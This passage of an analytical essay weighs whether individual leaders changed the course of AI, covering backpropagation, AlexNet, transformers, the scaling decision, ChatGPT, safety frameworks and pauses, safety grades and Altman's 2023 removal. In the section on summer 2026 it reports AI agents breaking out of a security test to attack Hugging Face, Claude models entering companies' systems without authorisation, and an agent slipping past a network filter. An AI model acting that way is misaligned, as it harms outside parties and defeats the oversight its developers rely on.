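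Collaborators therefore couldn't fully replace the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whether the field as a whole could. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 stars had worked before dying with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. After a star died, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. By the fifth year, the extra papers from everyone else fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones.

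Most of the extra papers came from people who had previously worked on other subjects, not from the star's old competitors. These papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work. They seldom overturned what the field already believed.

Only three of the 452 stars had sat on grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so few could have blocked outsiders directly. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist deterred them. The newcomers arrived mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Losing a leading scientist may therefore change a field's direction but not the amount of work it produces, partly because the scientist's presence had discouraged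 people who would take the field elsewhere.

This evidence only partly applies to AI. The stars in the 2019 study had a median age of 61 when they died, so most had probably already made their main discoveries. The study therefore shows who carries on a field after a star dies, not whether someone else would have started it. The researchers also warned against applying their results to sciences where a few huge teams do most of the work, as in particle physics. Training the largest AI models has become more like particle physics than like the work of a typical biology laboratory.

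### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all neural networks, is probably AI's clearest example of multiple discovery. To improve a network's weights, a programmer needs to know how a small change in each one would affect the network's error. Testing them one at a time would take a separate run of the network for every weight. Backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, multiplying the effect of each step by the effect of the next. This finds the effect of every weight with roughly as much computation as a few runs, which makes it practical to train a network with billions of weights.

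| Year | Who | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, separately | Derived similar calculations for planning flight paths |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Published the general method for computer programs, without mentioning neural networks |
| 1974–82 | Paul Werbos | Developed the idea of using it to train neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker and Yann LeCun, separately | Described versions for neural networks |
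| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Showed that networks trained this way learn useful internal features |

So many people discovered backpropagation that AI would very probably have had it even if one of them had chosen another career. But the table also shows that more than a decade passed between Linnainmaa's publication and the paper that made the method popular. Fewer people were in a position to persuade the field to use backpropagation than to discover it, so Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams may have brought forward its widespread use by several years. Even so, computers were too slow for most of the applications that later made it famous.

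### AlexNet

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. They had trained it on two graphics chips. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a couple of years, most leading computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

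Other researchers were very close to the same result. LeCun had used the same type of network to read handwritten digits since 1989. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained such networks on graphics chips, and in 2011 their system won a contest for recognising traffic signs, making fewer errors than the human testers. The accuracy of their systems was improving quickly. If the Toronto team had stayed out of the contest, another group would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two.

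The contest itself may have been harder to replace. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had spent years collecting and labelling millions of photographs while most of their field worked on better algorithms. Without a test of that size, sceptics might have taken longer to accept neural networks, whose advantage was less obvious on small sets of images. But this too suggests only a delay, since by 2012 the internet was full of photographs and companies such as Google had good reasons to want software that could sort them.

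AlexNet also affected where its creators worked. Google bought the three researchers' company in 2013, and Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. If another team had won in 2012, other people would have received the fame and job offers, which could have affected the later decision to build much larger language models.

### The transformer

Before 2017, most translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step depended on the one before, so the programs could not make full use of graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. Eight researchers at Google removed this limitation with the transformer. It uses a technique called attention to compare every word directly with the others, and during training it can process all the words in a passage together.

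"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, building on attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added to a recurrent network in 2014. Researchers also already knew that recurrent networks were slow to train because they process words one at a time. A month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation system that avoided this bottleneck by using convolutional networks, like those in AlexNet. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the Facebook system scored 25.2, the smaller of two transformers scored 27.3, and the larger scored 28.4. Compared with the Facebook system, the larger transformer took more computing power to train and the smaller one took about a third as much.

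A fast replacement for recurrent networks would almost certainly have arrived by the end of the decade, because several groups were working on the problem and all of them recognised it as important. It might not have been the transformer. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a design without attention that matched transformers of similar size in their tests, which went up to about 3 billion weights. Mamba came six years after the transformer and drew on research done in between, so it doesn't prove that the same design was within reach in 2017. But it suggests that language models could have taken another form, especially as the transformer's success owed much to how well it suited existing chips (the hardware lottery).

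### The decision to build much larger language models

By 2020, the evidence that larger models would work better was not secret. In December 2017, a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors fell in a predictable way as they increased the training data, in tasks from translation to speech recognition. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a similar rule for language models. When data and computing power are plentiful, the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) depends on its number of weights, *N*:

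**loss = (constant ÷ N)^0.076**

Ten times as many weights should therefore cut the loss by about 16%. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, from May 2020, had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. The formula predicts that this increase would cut the loss by about 30%.

Google was better placed to take this step. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2017 they built a different type of language model with up to 137 billion weights, though it used only a small part of them for each word. Outside estimates put the computing cost of one GPT-3 training run at about $5 million, while Google's parent company spent more than $27 billion on research and development in 2020. So a lack of money or knowledge at Google doesn't explain why a much smaller company took the step first.

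OpenAI's leaders seem to have been more confident that the trend would continue and that the result would be worth having. Sutskever had argued for large networks for years. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's head of research, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, where he had seen models improve steadily as they grew. Clancy considers ideas most fragile when most people can see their importance only afterwards, and the very large language model was such an idea.

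This makes the decision to scale a more likely case of individual influence than the discoveries that preceded it, though the influence was probably on timing. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, before GPT-3 appeared. Both companies had seen GPT-2, so their models are not independent evidence, but computing power was getting cheaper every year and each increase in size was improving results. Without OpenAI, something like GPT-3 might have come one to three years later, perhaps from Google, though that range is a judgement that nobody has a good way to test.

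### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced LaMDA, a comparable conversational system, 18 months earlier but had not opened it to the general public, partly because its managers feared wrong answers would damage its reputation. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted Google to release their chatbot. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it then.

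Even without ChatGPT, millions of people would therefore soon have been talking to chatbots. OpenAI's staff did not think they were making a historic decision. They presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and the model behind it was a modest improvement on one that software developers could already use. But by January 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to the bank UBS.

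The release of ChatGPT most clearly changed its competitors' behaviour. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for a year and a half, but began opening its chatbot Bard to users less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. This compares only one company before and after the release, and Google might have been planning a launch anyway. Still, the change was so large that it is hard to believe Google would have moved as quickly without a competitor's success. Another company could have had that success, though, and Character.AI and Anthropic were both in a position to try. If another company had gone first, the commercial race might have started several months or a year later, and OpenAI might have been one laboratory among several instead of the owner of the industry's best-known product.

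### Why fast copying doesn't prove inevitability

Leads in AI tend to be short. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

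The four-month lag measures how long it takes to follow a company that has already succeeded, not how much later the advance would have arrived without that company. Suppose that 20 laboratories each had a 10% chance per year of discovering a technique unaided. The chance that at least one of them would find it within a year would be 88%. If only one laboratory were looking, with the same 10% chance, the average wait would be ten years. In either case, a competitor might copy the technique four months after it was demonstrated.

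A demonstration helps competitors even when the company keeps its method secret. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and did not publish its training method, but it published charts showing that the model's scores rose with more training by trial and error and with more computing time for each answer. Competitors then knew that this approach worked and was worth a great deal of money. Before that, they would have had to choose it from dozens of ideas that might not have worked.

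Evidence that a follower would have made the same advance alone must date from before the pioneer's demonstration. Some exists for R1. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, DeepSeek published a method for improving language models' mathematics through trial and error, which it later used to train R1. DeepSeek was therefore already working in the same area, although o1 may have persuaded it to invest much more. The evidence for GPT-3 is weaker. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models of similar size about a year later, but neither had shown signs of attempting anything so large before GPT-3 appeared.

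Short leads limit what a company can achieve by holding back a technique that others have already seen. But short leads are much weaker evidence about what those others would have done if nobody had shown them the technique.

### A history without the people who worried about AI

The comparisons so far have each removed one person or company, but the policy researcher David Manheim has imagined removing a whole movement. In his "quiet timeline", nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on the dangers of AI, never influences the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

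Language models still appear in this story, because cloud-computing companies find them useful. But investment starts much later, and models as large as the real GPT-3.5 arrive only around 2025. Companies use these models to answer customers and negotiate prices, and treat the models' mistakes as ordinary software faults. Chips keep improving for other purposes in the meantime, so when companies notice the value of scale, they can increase it very quickly. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with forecasts made in our own world, but they have had far less time to think about safety. Manheim argues that the movement's absence would not have given the world extra time to prepare.

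He acknowledges that a story is not evidence, and this one changes many things at once. For example, it includes a European competition case that spreads advanced chipmaking equipment to more manufacturers, which has little to do with Yudkowsky. The assumption about chips is also questionable. Chipmakers designed much of today's best hardware because AI companies were paying for it, so a world with less investment in AI would probably have had slower chips when the race began.

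Critics of the scenario reply that the idea of thinking machines was already common. Philosophy students learned about the Turing test, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would match the human brain. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. One critic guesses that, without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less work on safety.

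That reply is more convincing about the ideas than about the people who acted on them. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of its first investors. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when few people took its goal seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a stake in the events he was recalling, and other investors might have come forward. But Google and Baidu also knew that larger models worked better, and neither committed to building them as OpenAI did. If belief in human-level AI explains that difference, removing the people who spread the belief could have delayed AI by more than a year.

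The two sides disagree less about safety, since both expect that less safety work would have been done without the pioneers. How much less depends on whether companies would have needed that work anyway. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later applied this approach to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI also used the approach to train ChatGPT.

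In Manheim's story, companies skip such training because it is expensive. That seems unlikely once chatbots have paying customers, who notice rude or useless answers and can go elsewhere. Customers are much less likely to notice that a model behaves well only during tests. Research on that kind of failure had no obvious buyer in the 2010s and depended heavily on a few people who thought it mattered.

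## Do AI companies with different leaders behave differently?

Several people who thought such research mattered, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 and now run it. The two companies use similar chips, sell similar models and compete for many of the same customers. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with both. If leaders matter, these companies should make noticeably different choices, especially about how they test and release their models.

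### Why the comparison is not a clean one

The companies differ in much more than who runs them. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors and revenue from their models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, who may prefer a cautious supplier, so its caution could partly be a commercial strategy that any chief executive would follow. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, while Hassabis runs one part of Google and answers to Pichai.

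Researchers also choose whom to work for, so a difference between two labs may show only that their leaders attract different staff. Suppose two labs each employ 100 researchers, and 20 at each lab would push to delay a risky model. If 15 of the cautious researchers at the first lab swap places with 15 less cautious ones at the second, the first lab will have 5 cautious researchers and the second will have 35. The labs will look very different, but the industry will still employ the same 40 cautious people.

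Following one policy over several years avoids part of this problem, because the order of events gives some indication of who influenced whom.

### A safety policy spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled wondering early in his career whether to work on AI at all. Part of his answer was that its risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. Anyone who runs an AI company has an interest in believing this, but one way to check it is to look at Anthropic's own safety policy.

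Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

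Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would copy the policy and governments would turn it into law. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. They said the frameworks had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

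OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published safety frameworks even if Anthropic hadn't published one first, because they had other reasons to act. The research group ARC Evals, now called METR, was already promoting this kind of policy. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI replied by describing a similar policy it was developing. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. Anthropic's leaders more plausibly affected when the other companies published and the format they used, which lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them.

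### The pledge to pause disappears

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached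 a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

The argument about careless competitors depends on what customers would do during a pause. In an invented example, a careful company has 30% of the market, and its competitors are twice as risky per customer. The total risk is (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 2) = 1.7. If the careful company pauses and a share *f* of its customers switches to competitors, the total becomes:

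**risk during the pause = 1.4 + 0.6*f***

The pause makes the world less safe only if more than half of the customers switch. If all of them do, the total rises to 2.0. Even then, the pause would reduce risk overall if it persuaded competitors or governments to cut the remaining risk by more than 15%. Williams and Freund think a pause could have had some effect of this kind, because it would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

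Under the new policy, most delays depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
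| All competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | To keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and publish regular reports on risk |

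Anthropic has not promised to wait if several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still included an appendix of Anthropic's commitments related to competitors.

### Influence or competition?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the industry's voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The four companies have very different leaders but moved in the same direction, as one would expect if competition mattered more than the leaders' personalities.

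But imitation could produce the same pattern. Companies that had copied Anthropic's policy might also copy its retreat, as Williams and Freund feared. The retreat also began before 2026. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025. According to Williams and Freund, the main change in 2026 was that Anthropic would start with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if competitors did too, or if it had a clear lead, rather than start with strong ones and weaken them if competitors didn't match them.

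Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting. He had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but he had written a report in favour of "if-then" commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out the report, and said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to hold the company to its policy. If even an early supporter of such commitments came to think them a mistake, circumstances probably had a lot to do with it, though people also change their minds for other reasons.

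How much a safety measure burdens a company explains the pattern better than either account alone. One company's leaders can apparently change what the whole industry does when a measure is easy to copy, but they have much less influence when copying it would hurt a competitor's business. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, including programs that block questions and answers about making biological weapons. It said their cost had been reasonable, and some competitors now use similar programs. Publishing a framework is also a small burden, and several governments have begun to require it, so a future chief executive could not just stop. A company that paused, however, could lose its position in the market, and none of the four kept an unconditional promise to pause.

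Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with nonbinding public goals, and competition has not made these worthless. One goal was to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as paying hundreds of outsiders to look for them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, the company was assessing its own work, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product.

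### The accidents of summer 2026

Similar security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic allow another comparison. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without authorisation, as Protos reports in *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

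OpenAI stopped the most work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered all other training of OpenAI's most capable models and any other work in which those models used tools. A week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

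On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. It is less clear whether Google held anything back because of the incidents. It announced its Gemini 4 Argon model at the end of September, with restricted access at first, and a stronger model, Carbon, about two weeks later.

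On this evidence, the size of a company's own accident predicts its response better than its leader's reputation for caution. OpenAI had the largest accident and paused the most, although observers usually consider Anthropic more cautious. But the companies had different accidents, so nobody can tell what Amodei would have done if Anthropic's agents had attacked Hugging Face, or what Altman would have done after three smaller intrusions.

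The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. By 19 November, Zvi Mowshowitz had reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 in October therefore waited only a few weeks for its successor.

### Pledges to slow down

The leaders differed more in what they said about the industry as a whole. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment, and that Musk replied, "Dario is right." Zuckerberg suggested three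 days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

As in 2023, Anthropic made a specific promise and OpenAI followed, this time within days. A matching promise can still lead to a weaker arrangement, and in November Zvi Mowshowitz described OpenAI's new evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". OpenAI also made its own proposal. According to Mowshowitz, it published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during the first stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the results to measure the industry's pace.

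Accepting evaluators is a much smaller commitment than stopping development. Before the summer's accidents became public, Anthropic and OpenAI had already endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause, but no company offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all these statements depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify.

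Anthropic did take a small step by itself on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, put the delay at six weeks or more. The company was also moving over 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of a leader's influence than the pauses in August, which followed accidents that would have put pressure on any chief executive.

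The delay also came soon after Anthropic gained public shareholders. It filed for a stock-market listing in October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, and its shares were due to begin trading on 19 November. Such shareholders often dislike delays, but they evidently did not prevent this one in their first 11 days. That is too soon to show how they will affect the company, especially as a separate trust and founders' shares limit their power.

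Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In November, Google's Gemini Neon scored 61, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of ability. Anthropic might lose its lead because of the delay, but the public might not wait much longer for a stronger model, since another company could soon release one. The delay may matter more for the model itself, if Anthropic uses the time to improve security and correct faults in training.

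### Is Anthropic an ordinary company?

Critics and defenders of Anthropic cite different decisions it has made. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange with Amodei in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, questioned what kind of company Anthropic was. Calvin's examples of Anthropic acting like any other lab included making deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropping its pledge to pause. He also objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

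Amodei answered by listing decisions that he thought an ordinary company would not have made. Anthropic had supported California's safety law, filtered questions about biology so aggressively that it lost business, delayed releasing its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. It had also supported export controls on chips and clashed with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been costly, but thought that Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

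Most of Calvin's examples concern how much AI Anthropic builds and how fast, while most of Amodei's concern who may use it and under what rules, so both lists can be accurate. This is what one would expect if founders differ mainly in how they want to build AI. But to show that Amodei himself made the difference, one would need to know what another Anthropic founder would have done in his place, and several of them left OpenAI for the same reasons he did.

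### Grading the companies

The Safety Index is the most systematic attempt to compare the companies. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. One area, "existential safety", covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (a B is 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0) and averaged them within each area, then across areas.

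| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

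Companies that compete in the same market can behave differently. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies still run by their founders, yet their scores are two full grades apart. xAI also shows that a leader's worries don't reliably predict how a company behaves. Musk fears annihilation, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company.

The three highest-ranked companies are much closer together. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, about one step on the scale (from a C to a C+, for example). The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap is larger than the reviewers' disagreements. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same poor grade in existential safety, where one might expect the leaders' beliefs to matter most.

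Where a company is based also matters. Grouping the nine companies by their owners' home country accounts for 53% of the variation in their overall scores, compared with an average of 25% for random groups of the same sizes. The Chinese companies work under different laws and publish less about their safety practices, so their leaders' preferences are not the only reason for their low scores.

Scores can also change a lot under the same leader. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition, in December 2025, to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though Zuckerberg and Musk remained in charge. Some of this movement may come from changes to the index. The institute added two indicators, a ninth company and a new reviewer, and for the first time xAI did not answer its survey.

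The index relies mainly on what companies publish, so a company with good but secret practices will score badly. The institute cannot check most of the companies' claims. Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute's work, such as whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral, which came last, said that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets people download and modify its models. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the summer's accidents, so the grades don't reflect how the companies responded to them.

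### Do leaders who fear AI make a halt more likely?

Some people who worry about AI think its leaders' beliefs matter most for whether the development of more powerful systems is ever completely halted. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ordinary technology executives would probably have reassured the public instead. People who hold this view think politicians are more likely to stop a technology when the people selling it say it could kill everyone, so the world is better placed than if these three had chosen other careers.

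Critics reply that executives began to take the danger seriously when they saw what the models could do, and that others would have reacted similarly to the same models. Well-known scientists already knew the arguments, and the public could have listened to those scientists even if companies had disagreed. OpenAI and its competitors made the models more powerful sooner, which left less time to prepare.

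Both arguments could be partly right, so the balance depends on how large each effect is. Suppose the world has five years before AI becomes too dangerous to stop, and leaders who fear it raise the chance of a halt from 2% to 5% a year. The chance of a halt within those five years is then 23%. With ordinary leaders, it would take almost 13 years to reach the same figure, so the worried leaders would have made a halt less likely only if they had brought dangerous AI forward by nearly eight years. But if their warnings raise the chance to only 3% a year, bringing it forward by two and a half years would cancel the benefit. That is within the one to three years by which OpenAI may have advanced something like GPT-3.

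The events of 2023 support the critics' point that there would have been credible warnings about extinction from AI without Altman or Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists, began to give such warnings that year after seeing how capable language models had become. Neither was running an AI company, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely.

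The events of September 2026 give more support to the view that individual leaders matter. Zuckerberg had seen the same models and accidents as Amodei, Altman and Musk, but only he argued against an industry-wide slowdown. Commercial interest might explain this, since a slowdown could leave Meta stuck behind its competitors, but xAI was also behind and Musk supported Amodei. So at least some executives who know what the technology can do would still not call for restraint.

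A willingness to stop if everyone else does also matters, even though it doesn't slow AI development by itself. A government that wanted to negotiate a halt would face less opposition from companies that had already endorsed one in public. Ordinary executives would be more likely to spend their money and influence on preventing the negotiations.

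## What do the removals of Sam Altman and Jensen Huang show?

A leader's effect is easier to isolate when one company loses its leader than when different companies are compared, because most other things about the company stay the same for a while. This has happened twice at the top of the AI industry. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 and returned after 11 days. Neither departure was random, since Altman's followed a conflict with the board and Huang's followed a scandal. But both companies had named stand-ins, and Nvidia also had a daily share price.

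### Five days at OpenAI

On paper, few boards have been freer to dismiss a chief executive than OpenAI's was in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of that company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no vote on the board. The outside directors owned no shares, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit everyone, not to investors.

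OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November 2023, the other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman, and Brockman resigned the same day. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave almost no details.

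Toner gave fuller reasons for the dismissal in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the next board blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors therefore dismissed him mainly over what he told them, so his dismissal is weak evidence of whether his decisions about AI were unusual.

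The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She and other executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, and late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in an open letter to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning and more than 700 by the end of the day, including Murati and Sutskever.

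On Tuesday night, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI that year and founded their own AI companies.

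### Loyalty or money?

The staff may have been loyal to Altman and unwilling to work for anyone else. They demanded his return by name in the letter, and several senior people resigned over the weekend before anyone had offered them another job.

The staff may instead have been protecting their money. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and the sale went ahead after he came back. Even employees who disliked Altman had good reason to sign the letter if they had shares to sell.

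Microsoft's offer made signing the letter less risky. People who threaten to resign usually risk their salaries, especially if few colleagues join them, but the letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Each new signature also made the next one safer and made refusing to sign more conspicuous. The letter therefore shows how many people were willing to threaten to leave, but not how many would have left. That December, *Business Insider* reported that employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft.

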